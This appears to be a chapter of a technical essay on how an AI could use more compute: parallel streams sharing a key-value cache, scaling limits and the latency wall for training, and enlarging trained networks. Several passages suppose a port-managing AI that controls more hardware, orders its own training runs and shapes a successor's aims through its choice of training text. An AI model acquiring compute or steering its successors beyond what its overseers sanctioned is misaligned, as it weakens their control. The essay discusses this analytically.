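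Ordinary copies each have a private cache. In *Hogwild! Inference*, every stream reads a common history that contains the task and every finished paragraph from any stream, arranged like a group chat. It then reads the other streams' unfinished paragraphs, and finally its own. When a stream completes a paragraph, the system moves it to the end of the common history. Rodionov and colleagues chose this layout because streams attend less to one another when thousands of tokens separate their latest text.

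Each pass through the network processes one new token from every stream. At each layer, the system adds the new tokens' keys and values to the cache before the streams read from it, so each stream can use the others' newest tokens before the pass is finished. Rodionov and colleagues give the example of computing x² + x⁴ for x = 1, 2 and 3. One stream writes a proposal to handle 1 and 3 and leave 2 to the other stream, which then writes that it agrees and starts on 2.

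The same paragraph can sit at different positions in different streams' views. This matters because transformers use the distance between tokens, and many models record a token's position by rotating its key through an angle that grows with the position. Recomputing the paragraph for every stream would take a lot of compute, so the system rotates the query instead. Suppose a key carries the rotation for position 100, but it belongs at position 300 in one stream's view. If that stream's query is at position 500, the distance should be 200. Rotating the query as if it were at position 300 gives the same distance without changing the cache.

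*Group Think* reaches a similar result by reserving a range of positions for each stream and filling in one token per stream at each pass. Each new token can depend on the prompt and everything all the streams have written so far. Both teams told their models in the prompt that they were working in a group, but neither trained them for this kind of cooperation.

### Four streams against one

Rodionov and colleagues measured the speed of QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on a single NVIDIA L40S chip. One stream produced 20 tokens a second, two produced a total of 36 and four a total of 69. Each pass through the model took 50 milliseconds with one stream and 58 with four, so the extra streams added little time, just as extra users in a batch do. But each of the four streams produced only about 17 tokens a second, so four streams would take longer than one on a strictly serial problem.

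The main accuracy test used 817 mathematics problems with no obvious way to divide the work. For the same number of consecutive passes, two streams that shared a cache got more answers right than one. They also did better than two streams that worked separately and pooled their solutions at the end. Adding a third and fourth stream increased the gain, though the benefit eventually disappeared.

Two streams write twice as many tokens as one in the same number of passes, so this comparison matches them on time but not on work. On an otherwise idle chip, time is a reasonable measure of the resources used, and two streams were more accurate than one for the same number of seconds. In a busy data centre, other users' requests could have filled the spare capacity, so the second stream would displace other work. The shared cache seems to help mainly with speed. Rodionov and colleagues report that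 a single stream with 16,384 tokens to think in solved 89.65% of 512 of these problems, and their charts use such a long run as an upper bound for the shorter ones.

Hsu and colleagues chose tasks that divide more easily. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B for lists such as 100 male names, N streams together at first produced distinct items about N times as fast as one stream, then slowed down as the list filled up. The streams split the names by culture and period without being told to. On the second task, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a five-point network, four streams needed half as many passes as one. Amdahl's law predicts that speed-up if a third of the work is serial, although here that third includes the effect of wasted and duplicated tokens.

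They also compared these groups with the same number of independent streams of the same length, so compute was roughly equal. With short streams, the cooperating and independent groups did about equally well, because the cooperating streams used some of their tokens to coordinate. As the streams became longer or more numerous, the independent ones repeated one another more and fell behind in most cases. The comparison measured how much of the task the streams covered together, which suits making lists better than writing a proof, where one wrong step ruins the rest.

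Some models performed poorly with a shared cache. Of the Qwen3 models that Rodionov and colleagues tried, the smallest, with 1.7 billion weights, strayed from the task, and the 4-billion-weight version did so to a lesser extent. The 14-billion-weight version stopped improving on physics problems after about 4,000 tokens because it kept revising its answers and replaced some correct ones with wrong ones.

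### A word against a vector

Keys and values are activations, the numbers a network computes while it runs, so a shared cache lets streams exchange internal states instead of words. A more direct way would be to send the list of numbers, often called a hidden vector, that represents a token between one layer and the next. These channels carry different amounts of data, as the sizes for Llama 3.1 405B (at two bytes per number) show.

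| What one stream passes on | Size | Compared with one token |
|---|---|---|
| One token, chosen from about 128,000 | 17 bits | 1 |
| One hidden vector of 16,384 numbers | 33 kilobytes | 15,000 |
| One token's keys and values in all 126 layers | 516 kilobytes | 240,000 |

A vector can carry information that is lost when the model picks a word. If a model gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%, then writes "left", the text doesn't show that "right" was nearly as likely. The vector used to compute those probabilities still contains that information.

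However, the ratios in the table greatly exaggerate the advantage for identical copies. A copy with the same weights and the same preceding text can compute the same vector, apart from rounding, by running that text through the network. Sending it the vector saves processing time but adds no information. A vector does add information when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't, such as a long document, and sends the vector instead of the document. If the two models have different weights, the receiver also needs some way to translate the vector, because the same numbers mean different things in different networks.

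It is unclear whether streams that exchange activations produce better answers than streams that exchange only text, for the same compute. A clean test would compare two such groups with equal compute. *Group Think* makes a comparison at equal length, but its control streams exchange nothing. Rodionov and colleagues compared streams that saw each other's every token with streams that saw only finished paragraphs. GPT-4o rated how well the streams cooperated, on a scale where 3 means basic division of the work and 6 the best possible cooperation. Streams that saw every token scored clearly higher. But both versions shared the cache, so the result is evidence that seeing each other's work sooner helps streams cooperate, not that exchanging activations works better than exchanging text. The ratings also don't measure whether the answers were correct.

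Sending the cache over a distance takes relatively little bandwidth. QwQ-32B stores about 0.26 megabytes of keys and values per token, so four streams that together write 69 tokens a second produce about 18 megabytes a second. If each stream may see the others' tokens one pass late, the 5 milliseconds that light needs to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre fit easily into a 58-millisecond pass, and streams in different cities could share a memory with little loss of speed. If the streams have to see each other's tokens within the same pass, they wait 5 milliseconds at each of the model's 64 layers, which adds 320 milliseconds per token.

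### When the streams count as one reasoner

Information in one stream reaches all the others within a pass. Streams with a shared cache are therefore far more integrated than copies that exchange reports, if integration is measured by whether information arrives in time to be useful. If the AI that runs the cranes in Rotterdam and Singapore worked this way, the Singapore stream could read about the crack as soon as the Rotterdam stream began to write about it. Nobody would have to work out in advance that Singapore needed the information, because the streams share everything they write.

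But the Singapore stream still has to notice relevant information in the shared memory. Rodionov and colleagues found that models trained for reasoning could focus so much on their own text that they missed another stream's discovery of a mistake, or even its solution to the problem they were working on. The system therefore interrupted a random stream every thousand tokens with a prompt to check whether its work was redundant. The models often then used what was already in the shared memory to recognize redundant work and change course, though not always.

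Two streams can share every word and still act for a while as two reasoners. Even if they act as one on a plan they have just agreed on, they remain separate when one has found an error that the other hasn't taken in. The most direct way to measure how long this lasts would be to plant a discovery in one stream and count the passes before the others act on it. If the count is small compared with the time left for a decision, we can reasonably treat the group as a single reasoner for that decision. The streams are also unlikely to work against each other, since they have the same weights and the same task.

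In Kelly's terms, such a group is a hive mind, because each stream could carry on alone. If one of four streams stops, the other three can continue without its help and still use everything it wrote.

A group like this can't absorb an unlimited amount of compute. Each new token in each stream attends to everything all the streams have written, so ten times as many streams means a hundred times as much attention computation per pass. In QwQ-32B, four streams of 8,000 tokens each together use about 8 gigabytes of cache. A thousand such streams would use 2 terabytes, and each could miss relevant information among the 8 million tokens. The streams could read only summaries of one another's work, but that would bring back the problem of choosing what to pass on.

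## Training a larger network on a larger cluster

An owner can put more compute into an AI's weights by training a larger network on more data. This can add knowledge or skills that earlier training left out, which faster passes and extra streams of reasoning can't do because they don't change the weights. Training can also use far more chips than answering can, because the training text already exists, so the chips can process millions of tokens at once.

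Training updates the network's weights after each batch of text. The system runs the batch forward through the layers and compares the network's predictions with the tokens that came next. It then works backward through the layers to calculate a gradient, which measures how much each weight contributed to the errors, and uses it to adjust the weights before starting the next batch.

### What ten times the compute buys

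The usual measure of progress is the loss, which falls as the network gives higher probabilities to the correct next tokens. A network that gave every correct token a 37% chance would have a loss of 0.99, the natural logarithm of 1/0.37. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which is equivalent to giving every correct token a 40% chance.

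The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The part above this unknown floor is the reducible loss. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks of many sizes to find the best way to split compute between weights and data, and the Chinchilla model came out of that work. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give the resulting law for networks with the best split as roughly

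reducible loss ∝ 1 / compute^(1/6)

For a given amount of compute, the best results come from training on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each token takes about six operations per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so a network with N weights needs about 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. For 70 billion weights, that means 1.4 trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²³ operations.

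An owner with ten times the compute should therefore train a network with 3.2 times as many weights on 3.2 times as much text. The reducible loss then falls by 32%. If it starts at 0.40, the first tenfold increase brings it to 0.27, the second to 0.19 and the third to 0.13. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute, and halving it again takes another 64-fold increase.

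The law predicts a network's loss, but not what the network can do. OpenAI reports that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, that GPT-4 could reason productively in writing, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody knew in advance which ability would appear at which loss. Even as improvements in loss shrink, they can bring large gains in ability, and OpenAI expects this to become more pronounced as models approach the floor. The compute needed to reach a given loss also depends heavily on where the floor is. If compute alone had reduced the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, then under the law it would have taken 3 times as much compute with a floor of zero, but 53 times as much with a floor of 0.6.

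### The critical batch size

Training a network in a few enormous updates wastes text, even if the owner has enough chips to do it. Each gradient is an estimate, made from one batch, of the corrections that would help across all text. When the batch is small, the estimate is noisy, and doubling the batch improves it enough to halve the number of updates needed. A very large batch already gives an accurate estimate, so doubling the batch achieves almost nothing. The critical batch size is roughly where the returns begin to fall off.

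Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

The noise scale, which serves as the critical batch size, is the batch size at which an update makes half of the maximum progress. Suppose it is 4 million tokens. A batch of 1 million tokens then makes 20% of the maximum progress, a batch of 4 million makes 50% and a batch of 16 million makes 80%. Quadrupling the batch from 1 million to 4 million tokens multiplies progress by 2.5, but quadrupling it again to 16 million multiplies progress by only 1.6.

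Better networks can use larger batches because their errors are smaller, and it takes more examples to work out which corrections would help. Similarly, it takes more tosses to detect the bias of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time than of one that does so 60% of the time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this that the critical batch size grows as the reducible loss shrinks, in proportion to compute^(1/6). Ten times the compute then allows batches 1.5 times as large. But the run needs 3.2 times as much text, so it needs about 2.2 times as many updates, each of which has to wait for the one before.

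### The latency wall

These updates eventually fill all the time available. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph model a network as a stack of blocks, each with two large multiplications. An update must perform both multiplications in every block once going forward and once going back, so it takes four steps per block, in strict order.

In their model, each step takes at least 9 microseconds, however many chips share it. About half of that is overhead on the chip. They found that even a very small multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. The other half is the time chips take to exchange results. An update to a network with 100 blocks takes 400 steps, and therefore at least 3.6 milliseconds.

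A run of three months lasts 7.8 million seconds, which leaves room for about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens each, they get through 8.6 quadrillion tokens. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough text for a network of 430 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations. This is the latency wall. With the same assumptions, no amount of extra hardware can train a larger network properly in three months. As a formula,

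largest number of weights = training time × batch size / (80 × blocks × delay per step)

The 80 comes from multiplying four steps per block by 20 tokens per weight. Since compute grows with the square of the number of weights, doubling the batch size or halving the delay raises the compute limit fourfold. Squaring also magnifies any error in the assumptions, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that such estimates may be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

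A run at the wall would need 1.4 billion H100 chips, each working at its top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Developers would probably run out of money before reaching that scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even a 10³⁰-operation run would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

### Where chips begin to sit idle

Efficiency falls well before training reaches the limit. A run with a fixed deadline needs chips in proportion to its total compute, which grows with the square of the network's size. The work in each update grows more slowly, in proportion to the number of weights times the batch size. If the network becomes ten times as large, the run needs a hundred times as many chips, but each update contains only about 22 times as much work, so each chip does about a fifth as much work per update.

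Small shares of the work are inefficient because the arithmetic shrinks faster than the data a chip has to move. Multiplying two square tables with d numbers on a side takes d³ multiplications, but the chip moves only 3d² numbers in and out of memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. On an H100, the arithmetic and the data movement take equal time when d is about 900. With smaller tables, the arithmetic units sit idle while data moves to and from memory, and a similar problem arises on the links between chips.

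Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a program that tries every way of dividing a run among chips to find the smallest cluster that can finish in three months. It combines tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism with data parallelism, in which groups of chips process different parts of a batch and pool their gradients. They count a fall in utilisation, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity in use, as serious when it drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For ordinary networks on H100s, this happens at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, explains the same work in *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* and estimates that a network at this point would have around 15 trillion weights. A run of that size would keep at least 1.3 million H100s busy for three months. The older A100 has a slightly higher limit, 3 × 10²⁸, because NVIDIA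 increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its memory and links.

Beyond this point, extra chips still help. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation typically to fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would do roughly five times as much training. At the latency wall, adding chips would not increase the amount of training.

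### Faster links

Better hardware can move both limits, but only if several things improve together. The table shows the point at which utilisation begins to fall seriously in simulations of H100 clusters. In the baseline, NVLink, NVIDIA's fast network, connects only the eight chips inside each server.

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run |
|---|---|
| H100 servers on an ordinary fast network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
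| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speeds between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delay is about the most that anything like present technology could achieve. This would multiply the compute at the latency wall by a hundred. But latency improved less between 2017 and 2024 than any other aspect of performance that Epoch AI considered.

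The recent all-reduce software that Shen and colleagues tested helps a little. If its 2.4 microseconds replaced the 4.5 in the model for exchanges between chips, and the overhead on the chip stayed the same, each step would take 6.9 microseconds instead of 9, and the wall would rise from about 2 × 10³¹ to 4 × 10³¹ operations. This is optimistic, because the measurements come from a single rack, and a run at the wall would have to connect more than a billion chips.

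### Larger batches

Larger batches offer a much bigger gain, and most of the research since 2024 concerns them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assumed that the critical batch size grows with compute^(1/6). DeepSeek had reported an exponent of 0.33, which would extend the efficient range to 3 × 10³³ operations. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought this too optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's test models had trained on more text than is optimal under the Chinchilla law.

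A few days before their paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues published a law based on the number of training tokens, D. *Power Lines* (2025) quotes it as

critical batch size = 22.91 × D^0.47

Epoch AI, which gives the constant as 17.75, calculates that this law raises the limit of efficient training from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ operations. *Power Lines* also found experimentally that the critical batch size scales as a power of the number of tokens. According to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026), other work from 2025 likewise attributed most of the growth in critical batch size to more text rather than a larger network.

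*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the law to choose batch sizes for runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, with a safety margin of 20%. The law gives a critical batch size of about 4 million tokens for a run of 152 billion tokens, and about 700 million for a run at the latency wall, which would use 8.6 quadrillion tokens. The larger batch size is over 170 times what Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, and would reduce the number of updates from 2.2 billion to about 12 million. At 3.6 milliseconds each, those 12 million updates would take half a day.

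This is an extrapolation to a run with more than 50,000 times as much text as the largest in that study. Tests at that scale are too expensive, and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) notes that even at ordinary scales, the cost of experiments has severely limited research into the best batch size. But the latency wall depends far more on the critical batch size than on any property of the chips, and the newer evidence suggests that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main estimate was too low.

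Changes to the training method may help further. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, a 2026 study of a different way to apply updates, trained a small network on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of various sizes. Zhang and colleagues' law gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for a run of that length, but a batch of 2 million raised the loss by at most 0.004. The two studies may define the threshold differently, so this is only weak evidence that the limit depends on the method.

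The critical size also changes during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it in OLMo, a family of language models, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. The pattern was similar for networks with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training gave the smaller network a slightly better loss than its original run, with 43% fewer updates.

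### Wider and shallower networks

A network with fewer but wider layers can have the same number of weights while needing fewer sequential steps per update, and wider layers are easier to divide among chips. If the number of layers could stay roughly constant while batches grew at the expected rate, the scaling limit would rise by many orders of magnitude.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much ability a shallower network loses. They therefore fitted a rule to the networks that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained:

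layers ≈ 3.67 × (weights in millions)^0.27

The rule gives 120 layers for a network of 405 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 405B has 126. This agreement indicates only that engineers still choose similar shapes. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether another shape would work better.

For the 430 trillion weights at the wall, the rule gives nearly 800 layers instead of the 100 in the calculation above. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens because only the ratio of layers to batch size matters, and they expected both to grow at similar rates. With 800 layers and batches of 700 million tokens, the updates would take about four days, which is eight times as long as with 100 layers but still far less than three months.

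Shallower networks may also have a drawback that the loss doesn't fully measure. Because they apply fewer layers in sequence on each pass, they might need to write out more reasoning to solve serial problems. This would make their answers slower, offsetting some of the time saved in training.

Owners could also train for longer. A six-month run would quadruple the compute at the wall, but Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months because the hardware and methods may become obsolete before the network is ready. Owners could also reduce the number of updates by training on fewer than 20 tokens per weight, but this would use the compute less efficiently.

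### Training compute in 2026

Actual training runs are far below the latency wall. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a record of how the company's models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Utilisation begins to fall at 200 times that figure, and the latency wall is at 200,000 times. The largest known run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a fortieth of the level at which utilisation begins to fall.

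In 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest runs, growing about 4.2 times a year, to reach that limit in roughly three years. Companies instead found cheaper ways to make models more capable. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which let a network learn more from a given amount of compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026, in Chinese), Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

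One such improvement is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the network attempts tasks and the system strengthens whatever led to success. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of combined test results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. A scaling law for pretraining loss therefore leaves out much of what compute can do for a network.

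Companies also have other uses for their chips. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in Transformer, cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have taken at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI needed its chips to serve users and run experiments, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

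Compute still matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed much of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, whether a person or an AI thought of them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for this need reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

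The effects of better algorithms and larger runs are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who trained only small models would miss most of the benefit.

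An AI that controlled much more hardware could therefore use much of it to train one network. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing training compute from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁸ operations would cut the reducible loss by about 59%, with no new algorithms and little drop in efficiency. There is no evidence that companies have stayed below this scale because a larger network would fail to learn.

### A newly trained successor

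Of the uses of compute considered so far, only training a larger network can apply a million chips to a single set of weights. But the result is a new system. Developers usually start with random weights, and the model already in service doesn't change during the run. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay didn't affect the abilities of Claude Fable 5.2, which people could keep using.

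If the AI that runs the cranes in Rotterdam and Singapore orders a three-month training run on a million new chips, it manages the ports exactly as well during the run as it did before. The new network may be far more capable when it is ready, but it won't have information such as which crane has a crack unless the old system passes on its records. It also has its own weights, and the habits and aims its training produced. The old system can influence these by choosing the training text and tasks. If the old system keeps running, there are two minds, and the original is no more intelligent than before.

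## Enlarging a network that has already been trained

The AI that runs the cranes could create a successor by adding weights to its existing network and training the enlarged version, rather than starting from random weights. Engineers call this model growth, and it is the most literal way for a mind to take in more compute.

### Growth that leaves every answer unchanged

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced two ways to enlarge a network without changing its output. The first widens a layer by copying some of its neurons, the units that each compute one number from a weighted sum of their inputs.

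Suppose a tiny network receives the inputs 3 and 1 and passes them to two neurons, which turn any negative result into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two neurons' values:

first neuron = 1 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 2

second neuron = 0.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 1 = 4

output = 3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 8

Now copy the second neuron. The copy has the same incoming weights, so its value is also 4. To make up for the duplication, halve the outgoing weight of 0.5 and give each copy 0.25:

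output = 3 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 8

The network has grown from six weights to nine, but it gives the same output as before for any input because the two copies always have the same value.

The second method deepens the network by inserting a layer that passes its input through unchanged. In the example, the new layer's first neuron would multiply the first value by 1 and the second by 0, and its second neuron would do the reverse, so the values 2 and 4 would come out as they went in. This is even easier in a transformer, where each layer adds its result to the token's list of numbers, so a new layer that adds zero changes nothing.

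Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, enlarged a 12-layer transformer with 253 million weights to 48 layers and 857 million weights. Lok multiplied each new layer's output by a gate, a single number that started at zero. The original and enlarged networks gave identical outputs on a test batch. While the gates stayed at zero, changing any of the 604 million added weights other than the 36 gates had no effect on the network's answers.

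So the network is no better immediately after it is enlarged, although every forward pass now takes more computation. The new weights become useful only through further training, and even that may fail if the copies are exact. In the small example, the second and third neurons have the same incoming and outgoing weights, so they receive the same corrections and go on acting as one neuron. Chen and colleagues add a little noise to the copies to separate them, so the output is only approximately the same. Splitting the outgoing weight unevenly, into 0.3 and 0.2, would also separate them while keeping the output at exactly 8.

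Chen and colleagues tried widening on Inception, an image-recognition network. They trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual weights in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training batches, while one that started from random weights needed about 5 million. Both ended at the same accuracy. This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the narrow version.

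### Stacking layers and copying experts

Language-model developers often use rougher methods that don't preserve the network's output. Layer stacking places a copy of all the trained layers on top of the originals, so layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. The enlarged network performs worse at first because its fourth layer, a copy of the first, was trained on the first layer's input but now receives the third layer's output. Developers can also duplicate each layer in place, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3.

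Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, compared stacking with duplicating in place by doubling the depth of a 3-billion-weight model. The choice made little difference early in training, but duplicating in place worked better once the model had used about as much compute as the Chinchilla law recommends for its size. By then, the weights grew steadily larger from the early layers to the late ones. Stacking puts an early layer directly after a late one, and the drop in the size of the weights at that point was about ten times the average difference between neighbouring layers. Part of the further training then goes into correcting this mismatch.

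Upcycling turns an ordinary dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3. The developer makes several copies of each feed-forward part, called experts, and adds a router, a small component that chooses which experts process each token. The experts are identical at first, so the model behaves as before whichever ones the router chooses. If further training makes the experts differ, the model can store much more knowledge while still using only a few of them per token.

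Making the experts differ is the hard part. *Marco-MoE* (2026) notes that identical experts don't specialise easily, and resets some of the weights in each to random values. *SPRI* (2026) warns that this can damage what the dense model learned, especially if the budget for further training is small. Wang and colleagues found that a model that already has experts and a trained router needs much less disturbance. When they doubled the number of experts in such a model, adding noise of about 1% of the normal variation in the weights was enough.

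### When growth saves compute

A developer who plans to enlarge a network from the beginning can save compute by training it small for part of the run. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) gives the cost, compared with training the large network throughout, as

share of full cost = p × (small size / large size) + (1 − p)

where p is the fraction of the training steps that come before the growth. If the small network is a tenth of the final size and trains for half the steps, the run costs 55% as much.

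In practice, the result may be slightly worse. In *EMO*, Jin, Shi and colleagues (2026) began with 8 experts per layer and doubled the number four times, to 128, over 1.92 trillion tokens. The final model had 9.6 billion weights, of which each token used 1.1 billion. The loss jumped at each expansion but recovered within about 10,000 updates. The grown model used 10% fewer chip-hours than one that had 128 experts from the start, but ended with a loss of 1.017 instead of 0.994. This increase of 0.023 seems too large for the compute saved. Under the Chinchilla law, cutting the compute of an ordinary run by 10% raises the reducible loss by less than 2%, which here would be at most 0.018. The comparison is rough because the law assumes the best split between weights and text. The grown model also did about as well as the other on most of the practical tests.

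An AI that already has a trained network is in a better position, because the first stage of training is already done. Wang and colleagues trained a 17-billion-weight model on about 600 billion tokens, doubled its layers from 28 to 56, and trained the resulting 35-billion-weight model on another 300 billion. They then doubled the number of experts to reach 70 billion weights and trained on a final 100 billion tokens. The final model averaged 64.2% on a set of standard tests, 6.2 points higher than a model trained from scratch with the same compute as the two later stages.

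In the same study, the 70-billion-weight model scored about 3 points higher than the original 17-billion-weight model, which had kept training without growing until it had used the same total compute. The added capacity therefore helped beyond what more training alone achieved.

The advantage over training from scratch mostly disappears when the compute used to train the smaller network is included. Wang and colleagues found that growing the 3-billion-weight model to 6 billion weights worked about as well as training a 6-billion-weight model from scratch with the same total compute, and sometimes slightly better. It did worse when growth came so late that little compute remained for the larger network. They suggest using at least roughly as much compute after growth as before it.

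### A well-trained network has less left to gain

The tests on the 3-billion-weight model partly support the idea that it is best to enlarge the most thoroughly trained network available. The table shows the enlarged models' average scores after each received the same further training.

| Updates before growth | Score at start of further training | Score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from scratch) | 30.6 | 38.8 | 8.2 |
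| 8,000 | 35.7 | 42.1 | 6.4 |
| 40,000 | 41.1 | 47.0 | 5.9 |
| 64,000 | 43.3 | 47.8 | 4.5 |

Models trained for longer before being enlarged ended up better, but they improved more slowly afterward. With enough further training, the slower improvement could cancel out their head start.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this effect in more than 450 runs, with base models of 15 million to a billion weights. If a network trains on D₁ tokens before growth and D₂ tokens afterwards, the loss follows

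loss = floor + A / (D₁^a × D₂^(b − c × log D₁))

A, a, b and c are positive constants that depend on the method. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also reduces the exponent on D₂, so each further token reduces the loss by less. When Liew and Kato grew a model from half a billion to a billion weights, a billion-weight model trained from scratch started behind it but eventually overtook it.

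In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) had already fitted the same law to models with eight experts, two of which process each token. With their constants, training an upcycled model on ten times as much further text removes about 14% of the part of the loss that depends on text, compared with 31% for a mixture of experts trained from scratch. The model trained from scratch starts further behind but learns faster, so it will catch up if the run is long enough.

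For a dense model with a billion weights, the estimated break-even point between upcycling and training from scratch is about 4 billion tokens. This is a fifth of what the Chinchilla rule recommends for a dense model of that size, and the threshold falls for larger models. Upcycling therefore suits an owner who has a trained model and a small compute budget, while one with enough compute for a full run should usually start again.

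These formulas come from small models, and nobody has tested them near the size of a frontier system. Wang and colleagues' 17-billion-weight model had trained with about 13 times the compute that the Chinchilla law recommends for it, and growing it still worked better than starting afresh, though only with 400 billion tokens of further training. Liew and Kato's law also predicts that, after enough further text, a network trained less before growth will overtake one trained more. They trained one small model on about 2,000 tokens per weight to check this, but the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

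The size of the increase matters too. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, widened language models ranging from 14 million to 1.2 billion weights. Doubling was the most reliable choice. Beyond some limit, the larger network learned no faster than one started from random weights, because the old network made up too little of it to help. The benefits were greatest when the larger network trained on fewer than about 20 tokens per weight, and faded with longer training.

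This limits how much compute one growth step can absorb, since under the Chinchilla law an AI with ten times the hardware should grow by a factor of 3.2. It could double more than once, as Wang and colleagues did, but Mallik and colleagues leave open how best to schedule repeated growth. They also note that developers have seldom used growth in large-scale training.

Mallik and colleagues' most surprising result is that the method that worked best did not preserve the old network's behaviour. It multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the rest of the larger network with zeros and added noise to everything. This damaged the network, but it recovered its former loss within a few updates and then learned faster than a network enlarged by the *Net2Net* method. Mallik and colleagues think that exact copies keep the network too close to its old solution. In this case, keeping an AI as it is conflicts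 with making good use of its new weights.

### What the enlarged network forgets

Further training can erase old skills even when the network has plenty of room for new ones. Lok trained the enlarged transformer on books and then on computer code, after its original training on Wikipedia articles. After the training on code, its perplexity on books rose from 28 to 481. A perplexity of 28 means that the network is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

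Lok also tested whether the new capacity had worn out. Just after growth, the 36 gates provided 36 independent ways to change the network's output, and all 36 were still independent after the network had forgotten the books. The training had put the same capacity to a different use. Adding weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

Freezing the old weights didn't prevent forgetting either. In the book stage, Lok allowed only the new layers to change, but perplexity on the Wikipedia articles still rose from 26 to more than 90, because the new layers come after the old ones and alter their results before they reach the output. With the old weights frozen, the old skills can be recovered by setting all the gates back to zero, which restores the original network exactly. The training on code overwrote the new layers that had learned from books, so the network's skill with books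 can be recovered only from a copy saved before that stage.

This was a harsh test of one small network, and the training text changed completely each time. Wang and colleagues kept training on general text, and their model's average scores rose. Developers who need to change the text often mix in some of the old material. Liew and Kato tried this, with old material making up a quarter of the second stage, but they measured only how well the model learned the new material. Mixing in old text also isn't certain to work. In one of Lok's runs, which trained the whole network and replayed some of the old articles under a conflicting objective, perplexity on those articles rose to about 126.

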